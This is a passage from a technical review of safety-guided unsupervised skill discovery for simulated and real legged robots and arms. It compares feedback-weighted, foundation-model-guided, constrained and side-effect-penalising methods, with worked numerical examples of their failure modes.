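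The observation is reasonable for a hazardous area, because a robot crossing the floor spends many steps on each side of the boundary, and a mistake near the edge affects only a narrow strip. Luan and colleagues tested this by randomising labels close to the boundary. When the randomised band was one unit wide, coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,084 on North and hardly changed on Range.

A fall is harder to handle. In a 200-step episode with one fall, 198 of the 199 neighbouring pairs of states share a label, so the observation is almost always correct, except for the pair that spans the fall. Suppose the last upright state has a neutral label, the first fallen state has a bad one, and φ places them one unit apart with no good labels nearby. The upright state then has a weight of 0.73 and the fallen state 0.27, so the robot still gets more than a quarter of METRA's reward for moving while it is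 down.

If a fall takes several steps, φ can map the upright and fallen postures farther apart. But on Ant, φ has only two dimensions, and its training objective is highest when both encode position, so an upright robot and a fallen one at the same spot may get almost the same weight.

HalfCheetah is an easier case because it moves along a line, so its position needs only one latent dimension. Another dimension may then be free to represent how far the body has turned, which could explain why the no-flip test worked. Luan and colleagues didn't run a similar test on Ant, Quadruped or Humanoid, so their results don't show whether COLLIE would stop Quadruped from rolling.

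Labelling whole clips causes a similar problem. If a clip shows 19 steps of good running and then a fall, all 20 states become bad examples. That is useful if the robot was already losing its balance, but it penalises a good gait if the robot just tripped.

### Who gave the feedback

Most of the feedback in these experiments came from scripted rules that read the simulator's state. The researchers themselves provided the human feedback for HaSD and SRSD.

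| Method | Scripted feedback | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| CDP | All experiments | None |
| HaSD | All main experiments | 1,400 comparisons in the circular room |
| SRSD | All main experiments | 400 category labels in a two-dimensional room |
| COLLIE | All main experiments | 40 labels in each of five runs on Ant's Range task |

The 1,400 human comparisons took an hour, or under three seconds each, and the 400 category labels took about 20 minutes. Hussonnois and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then guided the robot in place of a person during training. The results were similar to those with the scripted rule but noisier.

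COLLIE scored 361.4 on Range with human feedback and 362.2 with scripted feedback. In the SRSD test, people and the script disagreed on 30% of the labels, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside a target. The learned skills still looked similar. Such leniency does little harm near a target, but it could matter a great deal at the edge of a hole.

In all three tests, people judged a path drawn on a map, which is an easy task. The tests show that a few dozen to a few hundred human labels can steer where a robot goes. Nobody judged a gait, a fall or a flip. People may disagree more about those, and three seconds may not be enough to judge them.

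*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns skills from the preferences of many people and tries to preserve the criteria they share. Yang and colleagues get their scores from pretrained models instead of people.

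## Steering with language and vision models

A written instruction can replace the videos or labels if a pretrained model can interpret it. The model has learned from large amounts of text or images, so it may recognise an upside-down robot without any examples of that robot. It can also judge far more of the robot's states than a person could. Yang and colleagues use pretrained models to score states. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to measure the distance between states.

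### Turning a sentence into a score

Yang and colleagues call their method FoG, for Foundation model Guided skill discovery. Its score f multiplies METRA's reward, like DoDont's guidance weight:

r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The score is 1 if the robot reaches a wanted state and α if it reaches an unwanted one, where 0 ≤ α < 1. Most of the experiments use α = 0.

When the policy received the state as a list of numbers, the researchers asked ChatGPT or Claude to write the scoring function. For HalfCheetah, they described the states and actions and asked for Python code that checks whether the robot has flipped over. The code compares the body's angle with 90 degrees. This takes one request before training, after which scoring takes very little computation.

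When the policy receives camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP converts an image or a sentence into a vector, and the vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. An engineer writes one sentence for the wanted behaviour and one for the unwanted behaviour, and the program compares both with the current image:

f(s) = 1 if cos(E_s, E_good) > cos(E_s, E_bad), and α otherwise,

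where E_s, E_good and E_bad are the three vectors and cos is the cosine of the angle between two of them. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* had used a similar step in 2023, when its method turned CLIP's output into a reward of 0 or 1 with a threshold.

Rounding the score to two values turns a small difference between cosines into a large difference in reward. Suppose an upright robot's image has a cosine of 0.24 with the good sentence and 0.22 with the bad one, and a flipped robot's image has the reverse. With α = 0, the scores are 1 and 0. Yang and colleagues also tried a smooth version that puts the two cosines through a softmax. Here it would give 0.505 and 0.495, so flipping would reduce the robot's reward by only 2%. The smooth version worked poorly in their tests, and a robot trained on that score alone, without METRA's reward, learned only static postures.

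The good sentence for the flipping test describes a two-legged robot that "stands normally", with no mention of running. METRA's reward already makes the robot travel, so CLIP only has to recognise an acceptable posture.

### Flips and hazards

On HalfCheetah with state inputs, the robot trained with METRA flipped in 56%, 56% and 83% of episodes over three runs, according to figures in an earlier draft by Yang and colleagues. With FoG, it never flipped. On Ant, a generated function that checked for a positive y-coordinate kept the skills in the northern half of the floor.

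The generated code still needs checking. The HalfCheetah function printed in the paper returns 1 when the robot has flipped, so using it unchanged would reward only flipping. Since the robot stopped flipping, the researchers presumably reversed the values. The printed function also uses the second number in the state as the robot's angle, while the draft's version uses the third. If the state begins with the robot's position along the track, the second number is its height, which wouldn't reliably reveal a flip.

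The printed function also has a subtler error. HalfCheetah's angle is a running total, so the function still counts the robot as flipped when it is back on its feet after a full somersault. This may have helped, because the robot could then lose its reward for the rest of the episode after one somersault. An engineer can find errors like these by reading a few lines of code, which is an advantage over a neural classifier.

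With image inputs, Cheetah flipped in more than 70% of episodes when trained with METRA and more than 35% with DoDont. It flipped less often with FoG and covered about as much ground. This shows that FoG can work from images alone. It doesn't show that FoG would beat DoDont under the conditions DoDont was designed for, because the floor colours misled DoDont's classifier in this set-up.

In the hazard tests, the right side of Cheetah's track and the bottom-left of Quadruped's floor counted as hazardous. FoG strongly favoured the safe areas and had higher safe state coverage than every other method except the hand-written weight. However, the sentences given to CLIP described the floor's colour, such as "Yellow-Orange" or "Green-Blue". The tests show that CLIP can match colours well enough to guide a robot. They don't show that it can recognise danger, because a person still had to know which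 colour was hazardous.

### When a zero score is too strict

Yang and colleagues also tried to stop Quadruped from flipping, a useful test because this is the robot that mostly rolled in Kim and colleagues' METRA experiment. With α = 0, it flipped less than 20% of the time but stayed near its starting point. With α = 0.1, it stopped flipping altogether and explored much further. The draft gives the coverage for each of three runs:

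| α | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 53 | 92 |

This is likely because an untrained Quadruped spends much of its time off its feet. With α = 0, it earns no reward in those positions, so it gets little help in learning to move. With α = 0.1, it earns some reward for moving while off its feet and ten times as much for moving upright. A higher α isn't always better, though, since the Cheetah robot flipped more when α was 0.5 or 0.8.

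Yang and colleagues asked people to judge postures that are hard to define. They trained Humanoid to look "twisted" and showed ten people pairs of videos, one from FoG and one from METRA. The participants chose FoG's robot as more twisted 90% of the time. FoG visibly changed the posture, though a twisted posture isn't obviously safer.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to test running, but they say no existing unsupervised method can get Humanoid to stand up when it learns from images. If so, METRA got Humanoid to move from images, but not to walk. To get around the problem, Yang and colleagues hung the robot from a string attached to its head. People then judged FoG's movement to be more like running 70% of the time. Since this robot couldn't fall, the test doesn't show that a sentence can teach a humanoid to stay on its feet.

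### Measuring distance between descriptions

Language Guided Skill Discovery (LGSD) keeps the distance-maximising objective but replaces METRA's temporal distance with the difference between two descriptions. The distance takes four steps to compute:

1. A fixed rule writes the robot's state as text, such as its coordinates and rotation.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments, receives this text and a prompt, and writes a short description.
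3. A second pretrained network turns the description into a vector e(s).
4. The program computes d(s, s′) = 1 − cos(e(s), e(s′)).

The distance between two identical descriptions is 0. The latent map φ must satisfy ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′) for states one step apart, and the policy's reward formula stays the same.

This d isn't a true distance, but Rho and colleagues use a shortest-route argument like the one for CSD to prove that it doesn't need to be.

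The skills therefore vary in whatever the descriptions mention. If the model is prompted to describe only the robot's position, bending a knee leaves the description unchanged and gets no reward. If it is prompted to describe an object on a table, the robot has to affect the object to get a reward.

Rho and colleagues tested this with a Franka robot arm that started as far as possible from a cube. They prompted the language model for the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and for the cube's position after that, so the arm earned reward first for reaching the cube and then for pushing it. Across 200 sampled skills, LGSD moved the cube an average of 0.5 metres, about five times as far as the next best method. LSD, CSD and METRA also moved the cube, but DIAYN and DADS failed to manipulate it. On Ant, a controller learned to reach goals faster with LGSD's skills than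 with those of the other five methods.

LGSD's prompt named the parts of the state that mattered, while the other methods received the full state with no such hint. Rho and colleagues suggest that LGSD did better on Ant because the descriptions focused on its x-y position, while the other methods responded to all 39 numbers in its state. The results show that a prompt is a convenient way to give this information, but not that language works better than selecting the same coordinates by hand.

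### What a prompt can rule out

To keep Ant in the north, Rho and colleagues prompt the language model to give the robot's coordinates when it is in the northern half. When it is in the southern half, the description is always the same sentence, which says only that the robot is in the southern area. Moving around in the south therefore doesn't change the description and earns no reward. They trained a separate set of skills for each of the four compass directions, and in plots of 150 skills per set, Ant stays largely within the intended half. The arm also moved the cube into the intended half of the table, but didn't cover all of that half.

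These prompts contain the full rule, including the test for whether y is less than 0, so the language model only has to apply it, which one line of code could also do. Another demonstration relies more on the model's background knowledge. Given a table with four objects, the arm learned to manipulate only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. That rule would be harder to write as a formula, but the evidence is four sample skills, with no error rate.

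Using one sentence for the whole southern half also forces all southern states to share one point in the latent space, because the distance between neighbouring ones is 0. If crossing the boundary changes the description by 0.3, any two places just north of it can be at most 0.6 apart in the latent space, even if they are 50 metres apart on the floor, because the route through the south adds only 0.3 at each crossing. In principle, this weakens the incentive to spread out along the boundary, but it may matter little in practice because training enforces the distance limit only on steps the robot has taken.

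### Upright, or on its back a metre away

Luan and colleagues point out that a robot's stable and fallen states can differ only in orientation or joint angles, so Euclidean distance may place them close together even though people value them very differently. FoG and LGSD both separate a standing robot from the same robot lying on its back a metre away, but with opposite effects on the reward.

FoG gives the upright state a score of 1 and the fallen state a score of α. With α = 0, the robot gets no reward for moving on its back. This resembles early termination, except that the robot can get up and start receiving reward again.

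LGSD doesn't rank standing above lying on the back. If the descriptions mention posture, "standing" and "on its back" are far apart, and the objective favours skills that reach both. For example, if the distance is 0.4, a skill whose vector points from upright to fallen can earn up to 0.4 by falling over. A skill with the opposite vector would lose reward by falling, so the learned skills could include both standing and lying down.

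| Guidance | A metre upright | Falling over | A metre on its back |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoG, α = 0 | Rewarded | No reward | No reward |
| LGSD, position only | Rewarded | No reward | Rewarded |
| LGSD, position and posture | Rewarded | Rewarded for some skills | Rewarded |
| LGSD, one fixed sentence for every fallen state | Rewarded | Rewarded for some skills | No reward |

The contrast follows from the formulas; Yang and colleagues did not compare FoG with LGSD experimentally. Rho and colleagues' Ant prompt describes only position, so it can't discourage rolling. Their Ant tasks have a separate rule that ends the episode if the robot's torso drops below 0.31 metres, which they believe encourages Ant to walk instead of roll.

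### Random and systematic errors

Yang and colleagues tested how wrong scores affect FoG by swapping 0 and 1 at random with probability b. Cheetah flipped more as b increased, but its coverage stayed at 29 until b reached 0.5, when it fell slightly to 26.7. At b = 0.5, the scores are random and give no guidance, so coverage can't show that the guidance has failed.

Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, because they average out. Suppose CLIP wrongly labels 5% of upside-down images as acceptable. If the errors are random, a robot moving on its back earns an average of 5% of METRA's reward. But if the errors always occur in one posture, the robot can earn the full reward by staying in it, and training favours the behaviour that earns the most reward.

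Yang and colleagues warn in their draft that robots may act in unexpected ways to maximise a model's scores, but the random-error test doesn't measure this. The closest measurement comes from games. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports that even when only 2% of a CLIP-based model's rewards were false positives in validation, the agent could do much worse in the test environments, where false positives were more common.

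The choice of model and the look of the simulator also affect the scores. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP's output directly as a reward, and a simulated humanoid learned its tasks only with the largest public version of CLIP. More realistic images improved the scores, for instance when a simulated car drove over a mountain texture. CLIP might therefore score real robots more accurately than simulated ones, though that experiment didn't test this.

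LGSD has a different source of error. The language model can describe the same state in two ways, which creates a distance where nothing has changed. Rho and colleagues reduce this risk by setting the model's randomness to zero and reusing stored answers. They don't report how often the descriptions were wrong.

### Motion, missing instructions and cost

FoG scores one state at a time, and a single image doesn't show speed, so a robot standing safely can look the same as one about to crash. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FoG may struggle to judge how a robot does something. They suggest scoring sequences instead, and Rho and colleagues suggest describing whole trajectories. Neither group measured how much judging single states hurts their methods.

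A prompt can also leave out a hazard. With the no-flip sentences, a robot that walks upright into a forbidden area keeps its full score. When Yang and colleagues added a second pair of sentences telling Cheetah to stay out of the area on the right, it stopped flipping but still entered the area. They found that a robot given several instructions might follow only one or not move at all. Their rule gives a score of 1 only if the state satisfies every instruction, so with α = 0 a robot that satisfies one of two scores no higher than a robot that satisfies neither.

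Training FoG with images takes about 1.5 times as long as training METRA when CLIP scores every second image. Scoring only every tenth or twentieth image is faster, but Cheetah then flipped more often.

LGSD may need a new description for every distinct state, so Rho and colleagues round the states and store the descriptions. A floor of 100 by 100 squares needs at most 10,000 descriptions. If the descriptions also had to cover Ant's eight joint angles, with only five levels for each, there would be about 3.9 billion combinations. The robot would visit only a fraction of these, but storing descriptions would help much less.

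Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, also argue that descriptions become impractical as robots gain more joints, though they don't measure this effect. Instead, they train robots to compete in simple games. In one game, two Ant robots try to push each other out of an arena, and a robot that falls over loses.

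## Constraints on cost, task performance and side effects

A guidance weight or a model's score changes how much reward unsafe behaviour earns, but it can still be the most rewarding option. A constraint instead limits how often the robot behaves unsafely. For example, the user might require that no more than 5% of its steps are unsafe. The program then searches for a penalty large enough to keep the robot within that limit, so the user doesn't have to choose the penalty.

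The problem is to maximise the reward R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C is a cost, such as the share of unsafe steps, and d is the limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into a single objective:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

METRA uses a multiplier too, but to limit the length of latent steps. Here the multiplier limits what the robot does.

### One update of the multiplier

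After each round of training, the program measures the cost and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. If the cost is above the limit, the price of unsafe behaviour goes up. If the cost is below the limit, the price comes down.

Suppose rolling earns a reward of 1 per step and every step is unsafe, while walking earns 0.4 per step and 2% of its steps are unsafe. At most 5% of steps may be unsafe, the multiplier λ starts at 0.5, and its step size η is 0.2. While the robot rolls, the fraction of unsafe steps is 0.95 above the limit, so one update raises λ by 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.

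| λ | Rolling, after the penalty | Walking, after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

One update makes walking a better choice than rolling. With a fixed penalty of 0.5, rolling would have remained the better choice throughout training.

The penalty weight λ can also fall too far. Once the robot walks, its cost is 0.03 below the limit and λ falls by 0.006 per update. After 13 updates, rolling again scores higher than walking. Real policies change gradually, which makes these swings smaller, but a robot that has stayed within the limit for a while can still exceed it later in training.

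A limit on the average also allows some violations. A weight of zero failed to stop the agent from crossing the busy road, and a 5% limit would fail too, because the crossing takes 10 steps, which is exactly 5% of a 200-step episode. To prevent the crossing, the user would have to lower the limit or give those steps a higher cost.

### Safe skills for a robot with two arms

*Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2023; a different group from DoDont's) applied a cost limit to skill discovery. Its method, SASD, trained a simulated robot with two arms and 14 joints to handle a box on a table. The paper describes the objective as mutual information, but the reward is LSD's distance reward. The latent map φ receives only the box's position and rotation, so a skill earns reward only for moving or turning the box.

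The user writes down which states are unsafe. In these experiments, a state was unsafe if any of the following was true:

- a joint was beyond 95% of its physical limit
- a joint was turning faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force on the robot reached 100 newtons
- a hand was moving faster than 2 metres per second
- the box was outside the robot's reach

A network called a safety critic estimates the risk of reaching such a state. Its target value is 1 if the current state is unsafe. Otherwise, it is

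Q_safe(s, a) = γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 1, this would be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. A smaller γ makes distant failures count for less. For example, with γ = 0.95, a certain failure 10 steps away has a value of 0.60, and one 50 steps away has a value of 0.08. At the simulator's 100 steps per second, 50 steps is only half a second.

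The policy then learns to maximise Q_skill − λ(Q_safe − ε), where Q_skill estimates the future skill reward and ε is the risk the user allows.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues state the problem as limiting the share of time spent in unsafe states, but their algorithm limits the critic's average value. If a 100-step episode ends in its only unsafe state, 1% of the states are unsafe, but with γ = 0.99 an accurate critic's value averages about 0.63 over the episode. The algorithm's limit is therefore much stricter than the stated one in a case like this.

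It is less strict about individual skills, because it uses one multiplier for their average risk. If nine skills have a risk of zero and a tenth has a risk of 0.4, the average is 0.04, which satisfies a limit of 0.05.

SASD also trains the robot to stay safe when a controller switches skills. Each training episode runs three randomly chosen skills for 100 steps each, so the second and third skills start with the arms wherever the previous skill left them.

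Lowering ε increased the share of safe episodes, meaning those with no violations. It had no clear effect on the skill reward, though Kim, Kwon and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other robots or constraints. Running each skill for more or fewer steps than in training barely changed the share of safe episodes. Longer episodes gradually reduced it, but it stayed above 90%. That is a good result for a simulator, but up to one episode in ten could still strain a joint or push the box out of reach.

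The researchers then trained controllers to bring the box to a target position, a target rotation or both. The controllers' reward contained nothing about safety. Almost every episode was unsafe when the controllers used skills trained without the constraint. Controllers that used SASD's skills were much safer, learned faster and performed better.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues suggest that the restriction speeds up learning because it leaves the controller with fewer actions to search through. They also acknowledge that the condition about the box's location provides some information about the tasks, since a robot can't position a box that it has pushed out of reach. SASD also beat a policy that learned each task and its safety critic from scratch, but that policy had no earlier skill training.

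The experiments ran entirely in simulation, with 16,000 copies of the robot training in parallel. Transfer to a real robot remains future work.

### URSA on a real quadruped

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used their method, Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition (URSA), to train skills directly on a real Unitree A1 robot under a cost constraint.

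In URSA, the skill vector z describes a behaviour by specifying the average values that certain features of the robot should have while the skill runs. If the features recorded which feet touch the ground, z = (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) would mean that two feet should be down 80% of the time and the other two 30%, which might look like a limp. In the main experiment, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress its input) reduced the joint angles and body height to two features.

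For each z, the policy has to

maximise V(s, z) subject to ‖average features − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0.

V is the expected future value of a reward written by the user, and δ is the allowed mismatch. C is a cost critic that estimates the discounted sum of future costs, Σ γⁱc. The user also writes the cost c(s), which must be zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones.

URSA's multipliers are networks that depend on the state and the skill, so a safe skill can't easily make up for an unsafe one, as it can in SASD. Both multipliers stay between 0 and 1, and the policy trains on

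(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)(‖average features − z‖ − δ) − λ₂C.

The safety multiplier, λ₂, therefore sets how much the cost counts relative to the robot's rewards for moving and for following its skill. The cost has no effect when λ₂ is 0, and it is all that counts when λ₂ is 1.

Only the features are unsupervised here. The main experiment rewards an upright body, and rewards forward speed only while the body is upright, so the reward alone would discourage falling. Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with two methods that treat diversity differently, so their results don't show how much the cost constraint contributed.

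Training on the real robot took five hours at 20 actions per second, or at most 360,000 actions. This is practical because URSA learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains the policy on short predicted sequences as well as collecting real experience.

The number of skills the robot learned is harder to establish. The program stored 4,096 skill vectors and aimed for 512 distinct skills, but 512 is a target the researchers set, not a count of successful behaviours. The skills ranged from crouched gaits to brisk walking, and some barely moved the robot. In simulation, they covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the skills learned by the comparison methods.

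The variety of skills helped when the researchers disabled joints or whole legs. The robot tried up to eight skills and kept the best one. URSA beat the alternatives in five of nine damage scenarios in simulation and three of five on the real robot, where each method had only two training runs.

Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell during those five hours, but they do say that a person had to carry it back whenever it left the training area. The experiment is good evidence that a real quadruped can learn varied skills in an afternoon, but it provides little evidence about how safe the training was.

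Earlier work had run skill discovery on hardware. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the more data-efficient version of DADS to make training on a physical robot feasible without any task reward. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues trained a low-cost quadruped for two hours without resets, in an exploration zone surrounded by a recovery zone.

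### How a fall can satisfy the limit

A limit of C ≤ 0 sounds as if it rules out unsafe states altogether. Whether it does depends on the cost. In the main experiment, the cost was

c = 0.7 − u,

where u measures how upright the body is. This is negative in safe states, so time spent upright can cancel time spent on the ground.

For example, suppose u is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it is on its back. Each upright step then has a cost of −0.3, and each step on its back has a cost of 0.7. The table uses URSA's discount factor of 0.995 and also shows an alternative cost that can't go below zero.

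| What happens next | Total with c = 0.7 − u | Total with c = max(0.7 − u, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Upright for good | −60 | 0 |
| One second on its back, then upright for good | −41 | 13 |
| Five seconds on its back, then upright for good | 19 | 55 |
| 20% chance of a permanent fall, otherwise upright for good | −20 | 28 |

With the first cost, the robot can spend about three and a half seconds on its back and still satisfy the constraint at every moment, including when it lands. When evaluated before the robot acts, the constraint even allows a one-in-five chance that it never gets up again. These totals assume a perfect critic, so more training data wouldn't close the gap.

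With the second cost, time in safe states can't offset time in unsafe ones, so the expected total is zero only if the robot has no chance of entering an unsafe state. Grillotti and colleagues used a cost of this kind in another experiment, where the robot learned to track forward and turning speeds. This cost added up the shortfalls in four posture measures, so the legs had to be in good positions as well as the body.

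The stricter cost makes the multiplier harder to manage. The cost can never be below the limit, so under the ordinary update the multiplier can rise but never fall. In URSA, that could push λ₂ towards 1, where the robot is rewarded only for staying safe. A learned critic sometimes outputs slightly negative values by mistake, which may be why λ₂ falls in practice. A small positive limit would be a cleaner solution, but it would allow a few violations.

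### Before the critic is accurate

A critic's estimates become useful only after it has trained on both safe states and unsafe ones, such as falls, so the limit offers little protection in the first hours of training, when the robot is clumsiest. URSA's world model reduces the amount of real practice needed because the policy can learn from predicted falls, but the model must first be trained on some real ones.

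URSA also checks whether a state is safe before adding its features to the stored set of skill vectors. This keeps the robot from aiming for the features of a fallen state, but it can still fall on the way to a safe one. URSA stores the experience whether or not the state is safe.

An alternative is to record violations in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each agent started with recorded demonstrations, some reaching the goal and others deliberately breaking the rules, and used them to estimate which states were safe.

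With too few demonstrations, the agents failed because they were too cautious. They often missed the goal, and the estimated safe region shrank with each update until almost every move looked unsafe and they stayed at the start. In one task, the agent needed at least 125 demonstrations to avoid this.

Quessy and colleagues reduced that number to 25 by deleting recent episodes from the training data after a run of failures, which stopped the safe region from shrinking. They also used skill discovery to generate the demonstrations, including the violations. This is a sensible use for unsafe skills, at least in a simulator. They found it easy to generate plenty of data this way, but hard to balance violations with useful behaviour.

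The robot therefore falls if the critic underestimates the risk and stands still if the critic overestimates it. Guidance was supposed to fix both failures.

### Diversity above a performance floor

A constraint can also set a minimum level of task performance. SMERL, DGPO and DOMiNO start from a task reward and look for several different ways of doing the task well enough. For example, if the best known policy scores 200 and the minimum is 90% of that, a policy must score at least 180 to qualify.

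According to the DoDont paper by Kim and colleagues, SMERL and DGPO add a diversity reward to the task reward only when the task score passes a threshold, while DOMiNO treats the diversity reward as the main objective and the task score as a constraint that every policy has to meet.

A floor on task reward excludes trivial skills if they earn too little of that reward. For example, a robot rewarded for running can't meet the floor by standing still. But the floor excludes unsafe skills only if the task reward accounts for safety. If the reward is forward speed, a robot can meet the floor by rolling fast, even if rolling is unsafe.

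The URSA experiments give some idea of what is lost by setting a performance floor. DOMiNiC, a comparison method, required each of its eight skills to reach at least 90% of the best policy's value, and its skills used the joints in fewer ways than URSA's did. In simulation, URSA coped better when a joint in the upper leg failed, but DOMiNiC did better when whole legs failed. A few strong gaits were apparently more useful than variety when whole legs failed, and many of URSA's skills weren't strong.

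### Why SMERL and DGPO stood nearly still

Kim and colleagues say the robots in their SMERL and DGPO tests stayed motionless because of the mutual-information objective. The way both methods use the DoDont classifier's score as a task reward could also help explain this.

Both methods add the classifier's score to the reward, so the robot can earn reward without going anywhere. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to a run, 0.6 to an upright robot that isn't moving and 0.1 to a fallen one. A robot that tries to run and stays up for a share p of its steps averages 0.1 + 0.85p, which is more than it would get for standing still only if p is above 59%. A robot still learning to run will stay up for a much smaller share of its steps, so it earns more by standing still.

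SMERL's minimum return doesn't help if the single policy used to set it also learned just to stand. The robot can then meet the minimum by standing and earn the diversity reward by slightly bending a knee. It never earns a reward specifically for travelling.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One way would be to replace the diversity reward with METRA's distance reward while keeping the floor. If the robots then travelled, the mutual-information objective would be the main cause of their staying in place. SMERL's skills don't always keep a robot in place, since controllers using them reached most of their goals in HaSD's circular room, though moving around that room is probably much easier than coordinating four legs.

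### Penalising changes to everything else

A robot can do what its skill asks and still knock something over on the way. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, address this by giving each skill one or more target variables, such as the position of a tool, and penalising changes to the rest:

r = (reward for changing the target variables) − ℓ(changes to all other variables).

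The first part can come from DIAYN, LSD or VIC, restricted to the target variables. The penalty ℓ measures the difference between the current state and the state in which the skill began, with each variable scaled by its range so that variables recorded in large units don't dominate. The user chooses the strength of the penalty and no multiplier adjusts it, so the penalty discourages change but doesn't enforce a limit on it.

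An earlier method, DUSDi (Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery), also tries to make each part of the skill vector control one variable, by minimising the mutual information between that part and all the other variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily prevent side effects. In their example, every skill for moving a robot arm's gripper knocks over a cup of coffee. The state of the cup then doesn't depend on which skill is running, so the mutual information between the two is zero.

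With two equally likely gripper skills and a penalty of 1 for a spilled cup, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Outcome | Mutual information that DUSDi penalises | Average penalty in Focused Skill Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill spills the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| One skill spills it | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Both skills spill it | 0 | 1 |

If one skill spills the coffee, DUSDi can reduce its penalty to zero by making the other skill spill it too.

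Both approaches learned 16 skills each on small grids. In one grid, the agent had to collect resources without trampling plants. In another, it had to fetch treasure from a patch of mud without tracking too much mud across the floor. DUSDi's skills collected the resources but damaged nearby plants, and they didn't clean off the mud after fetching the treasure. Over 50 runs, controllers with focused skills did better on both tasks than controllers with DUSDi's skills, and only the controllers with focused skills completed the mud task.

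In the test most useful for safety, the controller's reward didn't include the plants or the tracked mud. Controllers with focused skills still avoided the damage, while the others maximised their reward regardless of it. Focused skills can therefore compensate for a task reward that leaves out side effects, at least when the damage shows up in a variable that the skills were trained not to change.

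Focusing also helped exploration. In a grid with four rooms and four tools, a chain of focused skills reached about three to five times as much of the environment as a chain of ordinary ones. DUSDi did about as well as the focused skills.

These environments were grids with four movement actions, and Colaço Carr and colleagues leave larger ones for later work. On a legged robot, body orientation could be one of the variables that a walking skill has to leave unchanged. A robot that ended on its back would then lose reward. But the VIC and LSD versions compare only the first and last states of a skill, so a robot that rolled several times and finished upright might lose no reward. A penalty at every step would reduce the reward for rolling even if the robot finished upright.

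Hazardous places are also a problem, because a walking skill is meant to change position. The plants worked as a hazard only because each had its own variable recording whether it was still alive.

### Fixed penalties on a quadruped

*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (February 2026) combines a mutual-information reward with ordinary penalties. Its method, MOD-Skill, learned 100 skills for a Unitree A1 entirely in simulation, whereas URSA learned on the robot itself. The researchers varied friction, mass, motor strength and delays in the simulator to prepare the policy for a real A1. They report that the skills worked reliably on the real robot, but the paper gives no count of falls in those tests.

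MOD-Skill replaces DIAYN's single discriminator with three. One receives the body's velocities, another the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the third the joint positions and velocities. The reward is the average of three terms, one from each discriminator, and with 100 skills each term is at most log 100, or about 4.6. A robot that holds different leg poses with a level, motionless body can get reward only from the joint discriminator, which limits its total to about 1.5. It has to tilt and move its body to get the rest.

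The comparison with single discriminators shows how much this matters. Coverage here means the share of possible velocities and body tilts that the skills produced, not how much ground they covered.

| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and gravity direction | 49.6% |
| Everything, in one discriminator | 22.2% |
| Everything, split among three | 58.7% |

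In a 2026 experiment that trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, the single discriminator that received all the inputs had the fastest reward growth but the worst coverage, because most of its skills were motionless poses. DIAYN already had this problem, and it still occurs at this scale.

The penalties cover vertical movement, tipping and rolling, motor torque, joint acceleration, jerky actions and collisions. Their weights are fixed, so a robot can still increase its total reward through penalised behaviour if that behaviour earns more than the penalties subtract. Turning over at three radians per second subtracts 0.45 per step and a collision subtracts 1, while making a skill recognisable to all three discriminators adds up to 4.6. The paper describes varied poses, gaits and speeds and doesn't report rolling, but the penalties alone wouldn't rule it out.

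Other researchers have tried to avoid setting such weights by hand. *SLIM* (2024) uses several critics to combine rewards for useful, varied and safe manipulation, with little tuning. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* learns a parameter that balances two rewards during training, and the resulting policy also ran on a real quadruped. Learning the balance saves effort, but it gives the user no indication of how much unsafe behaviour to expect, whereas a limit is meant to provide one.

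### What the user has to write down

All of these methods need information that pure skill discovery does without.

| Method | What the user supplies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| SASD | A list of unsafe conditions and an allowed risk | Occasional violations, and any danger missing from the list |
| URSA | A cost, a task reward, the inputs for the features and a target number of skills | Short falls, if safe states have a negative cost |
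| SMERL, DGPO and DOMiNO | A task reward and a minimum score | Unsafe behaviour that scores well on the task |
| Focused Skill Discovery | Separate state variables, a target for each skill and a penalty strength | Changes that the robot undoes before the skill ends |
| MOD-Skill | Six penalties with weights, and a way to split the inputs | Unsafe movement that is worth its penalty |

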